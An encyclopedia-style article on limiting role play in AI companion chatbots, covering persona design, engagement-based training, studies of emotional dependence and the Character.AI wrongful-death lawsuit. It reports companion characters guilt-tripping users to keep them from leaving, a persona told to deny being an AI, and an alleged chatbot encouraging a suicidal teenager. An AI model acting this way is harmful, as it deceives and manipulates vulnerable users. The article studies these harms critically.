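# Limiting or removing role play in AI companion chatbots

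## How role play works in a companion chatbot and what limiting it can mean

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Well-known examples are Replika, an app from 2017 that offers each user an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI, a website where users write characters for one another to talk to. Most companion chatbots rely on role play, in which the chatbot, and often the user, speaks as a character in a shared fiction. The character may be a girlfriend, a brother, a therapist or the hero of a novel. Since 2023, companies and governments have restricted or removed this kind of role play because critics say it makes some users emotionally dependent and leads to scenes of sex, violence or self-harm.

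People confided in software long before companion chatbots existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever the user typed. Some users felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*). Companion chatbots now run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue any passage plausibly, including a dialogue in which one speaker is a devoted husband.

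### What counts as a companion, and who uses one

Researchers define AI companions differently. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, count an agent as a companion if it allows repeated emotional contact and people use it, or companies market it, as a friend, confidant, partner or coach. They distinguish "companion-first" products from "assistant-first" ones such as ChatGPT, which some people also use for comfort. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, use a broader definition that includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so ChatGPT can be a companion for one user and a search tool for another. The difference matters for regulation because a law has to specify which products it covers.

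A persona is the fixed name, history, manner and relationship to the user that a chatbot has instructions to keep up. An assistant without a persona can still be friendly and use the user's first name, but if the user asks what it had for dinner, it will normally answer that it is an AI and does not eat. A chatbot with a persona can answer in character. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion named "Day", instructed it to present itself as a human, and had 22 adults chat with it over about a month. When Day mentioned leftover pizza, one participant asked how an AI could eat it, and Day replied, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day".

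Estimates of companion use depend heavily on the wording of the question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support (*Americans and AI 2026*). The share was 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Both uses are much more common among young adults. In Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of 18- to 29-year-olds reported using chatbots for support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of people 65 and over.

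Estimates for teenagers vary much more. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gave the highest, 72%, from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. But Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that the survey's definition of companions included general tools such as ChatGPT alongside Replika and Character.AI. A teenager who had chatted idly with ChatGPT could therefore count as a companion user. According to slides by Robb, an author of the study, 33% used companions for social interaction and relationships. Pew Research Center asked the same age group about particular uses in the autumn of 2025 and found that 16% had had casual conversations with a chatbot and 12% had sought emotional support or advice. In March 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that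 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, though only 5% did so daily. So somewhere between one in eight and one in three American teenagers have used a chatbot in the way that worries critics, and far fewer do so every day.

Arguments about these users often refer to attachment and emotional dependence. Attachment is a felt bond with the chatbot. People also form such bonds with celebrities and fictional characters, but Smith and colleagues observe that a chatbot, unlike them, answers back. Emotional dependence is relying on the chatbot for comfort in a way that the user finds hard to control and that displaces sleep, work or time with other people. Attachment may turn into dependence, but how often it does is still poorly established.

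### How a character's reply comes about

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It keeps nothing afterwards, so the app has to send a description of the character with each new message to give the user the same partner every time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta developed the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, presents the model's input as three consecutive blocks: the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions; the character instructions; and the conversation so far. Many systems add a fourth block of stored memories.

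The character instructions are the persona in written form. Ordinary users often write them, and the result is then a user-made character. On Character.AI, the creator can fill in a short description, a greeting that opens the chat, a longer description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000. Lee and Joseph (2026) collected millions of character pages for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* and found that 33% had the longer description and only 4% had a definition. Most characters on the site therefore consist of little more than a name, a short description and a greeting, and the model fills in the rest from what it learned in training. The greeting also gives the user a part. Across 2.1 million greetings, Lee and Joseph found that creators often wrote the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other figures.

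The developer adds directions for how the model should play the persona. Companies seldom publish these directions, but researchers do. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) uses a template that first casts the model in a named role in "a fictional interactive story", then requires replies in the character's tone and habits, without invented history. The template in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) includes a card with the character's life story and personality, and forbids the model to step out of character.

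Memory is harder because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who supply models to the companion app Chai, gives a default window of 512 tokens, which is under 400 words. The character's persona always stays in the window and may fill up to half of it. As the real conversation grows, it pushes out the sample dialogue supplied by the character's author, starting with the oldest lines. With a window this small, a character can forget the user's name within a few pages of conversation while still remembering its own.

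Windows are now vastly larger, but developers still select and condense. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) the latest messages stay word for word and a program folds older ones into a running summary. After each session a second program rewrites the long-term memory, which one can set down as

m(r+1) = U(m(r), D(r)),

where m(r) is the memory before session r, D(r) the dialogue of that session and U the updating program. U keeps preferences, recurring worries and the state of the relationship, and throws out passing events and repeated goodbyes. Condensing appears to help more than it costs. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, compared a memory of summaries, episodes and a profile of the user with simply giving the model the full transcript, and the condensed version scored 11.4% higher on emotional intelligence. The authors mostly work for the company that makes the system,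 and another language model did the scoring, so the result shows better-looking replies and says little about how users feel.

Training determines what the model tends to do with its input, and in companion products the training signal comes largely from whether people keep talking. Chai published an early version of this method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict three things users already do (writing another message, pressing the button for a different reply, and giving stars). The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, four in the first experiments, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70% and the share of users who came back rose by more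 than 30%.

Meta's version, as Nie and colleagues describe it, leans more on paid raters, who see two replies and choose the more engaging. The reward model gives each reply a score, and training minimises

−log σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss shrinks as the preferred reply pulls ahead. Other raters deliberately provoke the character and mark every reply that breaks its description. Over successive versions, violations of the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% of replies. The team also tracked needless refusals and a "preachy" tone as faults. Seven of the eight models that Meta released after launch increased engagement in week-long trials. None of these measures records whether the user was better off at the end of the week, and a user who talks more because the chatbot has become hard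 to leave would register as a success.

### One message, two replies

Suppose a user writes, "I had a terrible day, you're the only one I can tell." The two replies below are invented but typical of their kinds.

A plain assistant might answer, "I'm sorry, that sounds really hard. Do you want to tell me what happened? If you trust a friend or someone in your family, it could help to talk to them too."

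With a persona added, the same model becomes Daniel, the user's devoted partner, who calls her "love" and is always home in the evening. Its memory block contains one relevant line, which records that her supervisor shouted at her last Tuesday. It might reply, "Come here, love. I've been waiting for you all evening. Was it your supervisor again, like last Tuesday? That sounds exhausting. Tell me everything. You'll always have me."

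| Words in Daniel's reply | Where they come from |
|---|---|
| "Come here, love" | The persona, which sets the pet name and the relationship |
| "I've been waiting for you all evening" | The persona, plus improvisation: the text puts Daniel at home, and the model makes up the waiting |
| "Was it your supervisor again, like last Tuesday?" | Stored memory |
| "That sounds exhausting. Tell me everything." | The model's general habits; the assistant's reply has near equivalents |
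| "You'll always have me" | The persona's devotion, and possibly training that favours replies which keep people talking |

This division is less clear inside the model, which computes every word from the whole input, but one can test it by deleting a block and generating the reply again. Deleting the memory line removes the mention of the supervisor, and deleting the persona removes the word "love". Yun and colleagues sorted the behaviour of Day along similar lines. They had written instructions for its steady character, its references to earlier chats, its casual speech and its curiosity about the user. The underlying model mirrored the participants' language and responded with fitting emotion without being instructed to.

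The largest difference between the two replies is that only the assistant suggests telling somebody else. Daniel accepts the claim that he is the only one, because a devoted partner in a love story would. A rater checking for breaks in character might well mark him down for recommending a counsellor.

### Kinds of restriction, from mildest to strictest

Restrictions affect different parts of this system. They are ordered here by how much role play an ordinary user loses, which doesn't measure how much good a restriction does.

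Reminders and time limits don't change the character. A notice that the user is talking to software, or a lock after an hour, is part of the app around the model, so Daniel's reply would be word for word the same. A timer does add an endpoint, which these products lack. Knox and colleagues list the absence of natural endpoints first among the traits they analyse, though they stress that their account of its harms is a set of hypotheses. Human relationships can end when people move away or grow apart, but a character stays for as long as the company runs it. A time limit ends only the session, and the relationship resumes from memory the next day.

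A company that bans certain content, usually sexual or violent scenes or talk of self-harm, interferes with the messages themselves. It can write the rule into the system prompt, train the model to decline, and run classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden) on what the user sends and what the model returns. Meta filters its characters' chats in both directions. Whoever writes the rule decides what to forbid, and Knox and colleagues note that Meta's internal rules at one time allowed "romantic or sensual" chat with children. A filter for sexual content would not block Daniel's reply, which contains nothing sexual. A content ban therefore helps with dependence only when the erotic scenes are what keeps the user coming back.

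A company or a legislature can also forbid whole classes of persona, such as lovers, relatives or therapists. This moves the check to the persona text, ideally when somebody submits it. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's system already rejects any new character that fails a required safety rule and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. But many people who create characters write so little that a reviewer has almost nothing to judge. A ban that checks only the persona text will also miss a user who begins with a permitted "friendly neighbour" and turns him into a husband over an evening's conversation.

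A ban on claiming feelings or a relationship applies to every character. Daniel could keep his name and manner and still ask about the supervisor, but he could not say "I've been waiting for you all evening" or "You'll always have me." The rule restricts the model's output and conflicts with training that rewards staying in character. A line in the system prompt may not be enough to reverse habits the model learned from months of ratings, so a developer who wants to enforce the rule probably has to retrain the model or filter its replies.

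One way to limit role play is to replace open-ended chat, which has no set plot, choices or end, with structured stories. The character remains, and the romance may too, but the user picks from options or follows a plot instead of typing freely. Character.AI has steered its teenage users towards this format. Because users can no longer write their own messages, those who came to confide in the character about a terrible day lose more than those who came for the fiction.

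Closing access for an age group blocks accounts before any text reaches the character. The model stays the same, and adults keep full access. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, as Lee and Joseph mention, and New York's ban on companion features for minors also separates users by age. These restrictions depend on age assurance, which means any method of establishing whether a user is an adult, from estimates based on behaviour to identity checks. Estimates will shut out some adults and let some children through, while identity checks require people to give documents to a company that also holds their private conversations. An age rule achieves little if nobody checks it. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's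 *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

Finally, a company can remove the feature for everyone. Replika did so with erotic role play in 2023. This was formally a content ban, but it took away a central part of the relationship for users whose character was a lover. The removal of user-made characters from Chinese apps in 2026 went further and deleted the personas themselves. Either change can cause companion loss, in which the company that runs a chatbot ends or alters a user's relationship with it. A new model can also cause companion loss without any change in policy, because it may write in a different voice under the same persona. Users can still role-play elsewhere after one app removes the feature, because a persona is a passage of text. A user who has saved a copy can paste it into a general assistant, which will play the part as far as its training and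 filters allow.

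## What studies find about role play and emotional dependence

Users of companion chatbots generally know that they are talking to software, but some become attached anyway. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) explain this by three features that companion chatbots combine. The chatbot replies to what the user has just said (contingent communication). It carries earlier conversations forward, so the two appear to share a past (relational continuity). It also has a stable name, voice and manner, and apparent preferences and feelings, which make it seem that somebody is there (perceived subjectivity). The early chatbot ELIZA replied to users but had no life story and did not remember earlier conversations. When all three features are present, users feel that the attention is mutual. Namvarpour and colleagues call this perceived reciprocity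 and propose it as a way of studying attachment, but they do not claim that it causes attachment by itself.

Of these features, only perceived subjectivity depends on role play. ChatGPT can respond to what a user says and remember earlier conversations without it. If role play adds to the risk of dependence, it probably does so mainly by making users feel that they are talking to a particular person to whom they owe something.

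Smith and colleagues, who compare chatbots with human relationships, see a danger in how little a chatbot character asks of its user. Friends and partners want things, and people learn to negotiate with them and make sacrifices for them, which often improves the relationship. A chatbot has no real needs, so its user gets comfort without practicing these skills. Some characters do ask the user to stay, however.

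### What users write about their companions and to them

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed them down with keyword searches. A language model then judged which of the remaining posts were probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based mainly on stated age but also on mentions of exams, teachers or parents. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. A model then picked out quotations, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original word for word. They sorted the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, into 53 topics.

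Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, though they said they knew the chatbot was not real. Another spoke of a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Others described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, or using the chatbot instead of revising when exams were close.

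A few posts concern role play in the narrower sense, where the user also plays a character. One user sometimes could not tell whether something they remembered had happened in real life or in a chat. Another noticed that playing certain characters often was changing their own behavior outside the chats.

The study was bound to find problems because its keyword search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social difficulties, and its instructions for choosing quotations favoured dependence and failed attempts to stop. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore make no claim about how common these experiences are or what causes them. But even a few honest accounts are enough to show that knowing a chatbot is an AI does not by itself protect everyone, which matters for any restriction that consists of reminding users of this.

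The kind of character might matter as well. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges in which a user expressed a need and a chatbot responded. They sorted the exchanges into ten roles. Friends made up 36% and romantic partners 31%, followed by coaches at 13%, while soulmates, philosophers and caretakers came to less than 2% each. The model then looked for six signs from a widely used account of behavioural addiction:

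- the companion dominates the user's thoughts and routines;
- the user relies on it to change their mood;
- use and attachment grow over time;
- stopping brings anxiety;
- relationships, work or personal goals suffer;
- attempts to quit fail.

Reliance on the chatbot to change one's mood was the most common sign overall, appearing in 38% of exchanges with chatbots playing romantic partners. Soulmates and romantic partners also stood out for dominating the user's thoughts and routines (32% and 29%). But damage to relationships, work and goals appeared most often with coaches (25%), followed by guardians (19%) and friends (17%), roles that a policy restricting only lovers would not cover.

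However, the ranking is too unreliable to base a policy on. The model identified signs of addiction with 80% accuracy in a check of 40 exchanges, and it counted even mild statements as signs. One user sent a chatbot boyfriend a picture of a burrito and wrote about blushing and being distracted at work, and Agarwal and colleagues count two signs of addiction in that message. Some roles are also very rare, and the figures for caretakers are based on only about 53 exchanges. The roles describe what a chatbot seemed to be doing in one exchange, whether or not anybody had given it a persona, so ChatGPT could count as an artist for drawing a pattern on a latte. People may also turn to a coach because their lives are already in disorder.

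Actual conversations are better evidence than posts about them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Three to five people read each transcript and marked any of 14 behaviours that earlier research connects with overreliance. They separately marked harms from the relationship with the chatbot, such as distress or a loss of confidence in one's own judgement. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, and at least one harm in 10.5% (12 transcripts).

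The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes mild behaviour. The most common behaviour, found in 58 of the 72 transcripts concerned, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Asking a character for a story about its life as a spy was enough to qualify, as was telling it about one's private life. Behaviour closer to emotional dependence was rarer. In 16 transcripts the user sought comfort from the chatbot itself, in five the user expressed no need to talk to other people, and in one the user kept returning compulsively. Most of the marked messages came from very few people, since five transcripts contained 60.7% of them.

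Harm came about in different ways in the 12 transcripts that contained it. One woman was distressed because she believed in the devotion of a character called Alaric, whom she regarded as her partner. She felt guilty for not making more time for him and feared that he no longer cared whether she came back. A man was distraught when Replika's show of devotion lapsed and it asked for his name just after he had told it about his wife's affair. The study cannot establish how often the overreliance led to the harm, partly because dependency appears on both lists, so some of the overlap follows from the definitions.

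Nguyen and colleagues also excluded 41 transcripts that were purely storytelling, because lines written for a fictional character may reveal nothing about the user's own state. The chatbots in the remaining transcripts still had names and personas, so the results apply to people who confide in a character but not to those who write fiction with one. The study had no comparison group of people who confided in a chatbot without a persona.

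### Cause or self-selection

The people in all three studies had chosen a chatbot for themselves. A one-time survey cannot show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people become heavy users.

Most of the research reports correlations, which could arise because chatbots harm people or because unhappy people turn to them for comfort. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*. Emotional dependence was correlated with loneliness, anxious attachment (a tendency to worry about being abandoned) and seeing the AI as human. Almost all of the studies were surveys, mostly taken at one point in time, and 20 of the 37 used college or university students. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) placed 36 of their 119 articles under AI dependence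 and also found that problematic use correlates with symptoms of poor mental health.

For *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. After adjustment for differences in health, household and other circumstances, these users scored 1.175 points lower than the others on a three-question loneliness scale. The gap was 1.610 points among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, and 0.671 among people with many. Among the users, though, each extra point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness. Such figures can easily mislead, because the same survey could be cited as evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness or that they deepen it. Both may be true of different people, or the loneliest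 users may depend most on the chatbot.

Not everyone is lonely when they start using a companion chatbot. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 59 Replika users in which about half had started out of curiosity or interest in new technology, and 24% had wanted support with loneliness. A user who started out of curiosity and became dependent would be stronger evidence against the product than one who was already isolated, but surveys rarely follow people long enough to detect such a change.

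### Trials that assign the chatbot at random

Random assignment deals with self-selection by spreading lonely and sociable people roughly evenly across groups. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics (such as what the participant felt grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or topics of the participant's choice. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

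Dependence was low at first, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less dependent than those who used text. People given personal topics were less dependent than people who chose their own, though slightly lonelier.

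This result is some evidence against the view that a more human chatbot, or a more intimate conversation, makes people dependent. But participants spent longer with the voices (6.16 minutes a day with the expressive one, against 4.35 with text), and the researchers lost part of the benefit of randomisation by comparing people at equal times. The advantages of voice also shrank among heavier users, for whom the neutral voice was associated with less contact with people and more problematic use than text.

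The most consistent pattern was that participants who talked longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, whichever version they had. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so, as in a survey, something other than the talking could explain the result. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they could not adjust for later events, such as a breakup or a lost job, that made someone both lonelier and more talkative.

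*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a second analysis of the same participants, found that among those who began with high dependence, dependence fell more with the expressive voice than with text. But the researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so the baseline already reflects any bond that formed in the opening days.

ChatGPT was not trying to be anybody in that trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested something closer to a companion. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available language model, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. A model pushed in this direction jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and shows an interest in them.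 The researchers could set the strength exactly:

h′ = h + λv,

where h is the model's internal state as it writes, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is effusive, and at −1 it is cold and formal. A user can talk a model out of a written instruction more easily than out of this.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned to one of five versions and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics, with a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

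The warm versions (λ above 0) produced more attachment than the cold ones (λ below 0). Sadness when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was 6.04 points higher on a 100-point scale. The other differences depended on both manner and topic.

| Measure | Warm compared with cold manner | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | +3.52 |
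| Relying on it, for instance by acting on its advice | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Feeling comfortable telling it personal things | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

The chatbot's manner mostly changed how people saw it, while the topic of conversation had more influence on how much they relied on it. On these figures, someone who discusses personal problems with a less warm chatbot may come to rely on it more than someone who discusses politics with a warm one. The warm versions also increased people's impression that AI is conscious by 11.01 points, and their belief that it really is conscious by 4.93 points. This experimental result supports part of Namvarpour and colleagues' account, that a chatbot's manner can create the impression that somebody is there, even in people who know they are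 talking to a chatbot.

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while separation distress rose. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. They found this combination in 23.0% of participants. About one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

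There are three reasons not to read these as rates of addiction. The researchers had made the comparison chatbot colder than normal. Separation distress rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. And the classification rests on the direction of a few ratings over a month, which is far from enough for a diagnosis. Participants' behaviour does give the ratings some support. At the end, 44% said goodbye to the model when they could simply have left, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation.

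Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the model's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. A company that toned down its most gushing characters might therefore make them easier to get attached to. A regulator who looked only for extreme displays would miss the versions with the strongest effect.

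Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversations with a warm version of a model made no measurable difference to participants' emotional health, loneliness or social contact. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so discussing politics may have done some good. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one.

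De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat logs, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The researchers then had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, it chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the character tried to keep the user from leaving. Some replies used guilt ("You're leaving already?"). Others used curiosity, such as by mentioning a selfie and asking whether the user wanted to see it.

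They tested the same tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the baseline was presumably low, since most people leave after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive.

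These experiments show that a chatbot's parting words cause people to stay in the conversation longer. They don't show that people become dependent, because someone who stays a few more minutes to argue with a chatbot may never open it again. Some of the tactics also depend on role play more than others. Guilt works only if the user can imagine leaving somebody behind, whereas any chatbot could use a curiosity hook. A company could forbid both tactics without removing its characters.

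### Relief from loneliness and practice for real life

Some experiments find that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot daily for a week and were less lonely after each session than before it. On four of the seven days they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. The control group's loneliness fell over the week too, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, so the chatbot did not cause all of the improvement. The researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days, which excludes anyone who quit because the conversations didn't help.

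De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief to users feeling heard. This is compatible with the results of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants also felt more positive after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, by 2.53 points out of 100. That benefit shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on their wellbeing at the end. A chatbot may well relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it in the long term. Whether that relief is worthwhile depends on what the user would otherwise have done that evening, which none of these trials measured.

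People can also use role play to rehearse. In accounts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, found it less awkward than with a person, and concluded that their gender assigned at birth did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and gained the confidence to tell a boy in real life that they liked him. A third found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to explain it directly.

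These benefits are more clearly due to role play than relief from loneliness is, because a rehearsal requires someone to play the other part. The evidence for them comes from single accounts, and nobody has checked how things turned out. But the accounts of guilt and lost sleep come from the same collection, so anyone who takes those seriously has to take the rehearsals seriously too.

### Role play apart from what comes with it

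A companion app combines a persona with memory, access at any hour and agreeable replies. A user's dependence could come from any of these, or from loneliness that predates the app.

Memory is the only one of these features that Kirk and colleagues varied separately. Participants noticed it, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it did not. They saw a model with memory as slightly more of a friend, by 2.98 points, but memory had no effect on most measures. These results count against giving relational continuity as large a part in attachment as Namvarpour and colleagues do. They don't settle the matter, because four weeks is a short time to build a shared past, and the warm versions gave the impression of knowing the user even when they remembered nothing. In the Reddit posts, memory matters most to people when it fails. Users wrote reminders for characters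 who had forgotten them and copied old conversations into new accounts.

Constant availability is harder to study because a trial has to limit access in order to control it. In the Reddit accounts, 1,553 of the 3,930 posts touched on the chatbot as a source of support that is always there. But participants in the British trial had one short conversation each weekday, so the trial's results offer little evidence about a teenager who can talk to a character from two in the morning until school. If constant availability causes harm, these trials will have underestimated that harm, and a time limit would address the availability more directly than a change of persona.

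Chatbots can also flatter users without a persona. Dagnino and colleagues note that early companions such as Replika already offered unconditional approval, and that general assistants now show the same tendency to agree with users. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this tendency to training on user preferences. None of the trials varied flattery on its own, so it is unknown how much of users' attachment to a devoted character comes from being agreed with.

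Loneliness and earlier habits complicate even randomised trials. Randomisation spreads lonely people evenly across the groups, but it does not show whether they react differently from everyone else. Fang and colleagues found that participants who had used companion chatbots before the study were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of it. They may have learned to depend on chatbots by talking to a character, or they may have been drawn to characters because they attach easily. The transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues read suggest that the seriously affected group is small, so an average over the general population could hide the effect.

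None of these trials varied the persona alone. Kirk and colleagues came closest, because their warm versions claimed feelings and experiences, much as Daniel does when he tells the user he has been waiting for her all evening. Their results are therefore most relevant to rules against such claims. But the warm versions also joked, shared confidences and were generally friendly, and no version had a name, a life story or a part in a shared fiction. A direct test would give two groups the same model, with the same warmth, memory and hours of access, and add the Daniel persona for only one group.

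## Harmful scenes on Character.AI and the lawsuits that followed

The trials of attachment and dependence averaged results from adults in short conversations, whereas the best-known case of alleged harm from role play involves one boy's use of a chatbot over ten months. Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a child's suicide. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

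### What Garcia alleged

Setzer talked mostly to characters named after figures in the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, and grew most attached to Daenerys Targaryen. He role-played under names such as Aegon and Daenero. In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), Garcia and her lawyers allege that several characters engaged in sexual role play with him, although he had mentioned his age in the chats. They also allege that Daenerys said she loved him and wanted him with her, whatever the consequences. In his journal, he wrote that he was grateful for "not being lonely" and for his experiences with Daenerys, among other things.

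By the early summer of 2023, according to the lawyers, he was spending more time alone in his room and had left the school basketball team. After that, he was often late for school and fell asleep in class. A therapist who saw him five times that winter diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app. His parents took his phone away after trouble at school, five days before he died.

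The most serious allegations concern how the chatbot responded to Setzer's distress. After he told Daenerys that he was thinking about suicide, the character allegedly brought it up again repeatedly. When he voiced doubts about a plan, it allegedly answered that this was no reason not to go ahead. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to her, and the character asked him to. Garcia told the senators that the chatbot never said it was not human or referred him to a person who could help.

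One conversation in the court record is harder to classify. Setzer promises Daenerys not to hurt himself and to keep living so that they can be together again. The character accepts the promise, then asks him to stay faithful and ignore other women's interest. The story seems to have given him a reason to stay safe that day, but that reason tied him more closely to the character.

The public has seen only part of the chats, mostly excerpts that Garcia's lawyers selected. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and according to the complaint, some messages in her son's accounts are labeled "edited". The lawyers state that the quoted screenshots are unaltered unless they carry that label. Garcia also said that the company refused to show her her son's final messages because it regarded them as trade secrets.

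Even a full transcript would not show whether the site caused his decline. His decline after he joined fits his mother's account, but it would also fit a boy who was becoming depressed for other reasons and went to the characters for comfort. The surveys of lonely users have the same ambiguity.

Because users write many of the characters, the lawyers also had to explain why the company should be responsible for them. Section 230, a US law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The lawyers argue that a user supplies only a name, a description and perhaps a greeting, and that the company's model generates everything the character says afterwards. They add that one character engaged in sexual behaviour when they tested it, despite written instructions not to.

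### The 2025 ruling and the settlement

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim, so Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling made no finding about how Setzer died. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which Garcia later attached to her testimony.

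The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, bars every claim because a character's output is speech that users have a right to receive. Conway accepted that a company may defend its customers' rights in court, as a beer seller once did for young men whom a state law stopped from buying beer. But the company also had to show that the output is speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it is "at this stage".

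The defendants had compared the characters to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway answered that they had not explained how these are similar. Courts protect video games because games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and characters, and the defendants had not said why words "strung together by an LLM" do the same. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Barrett about platforms that moderate posts. Barrett asked whether a platform's owners still make an expressive choice when they use an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it determine what counts as hateful.

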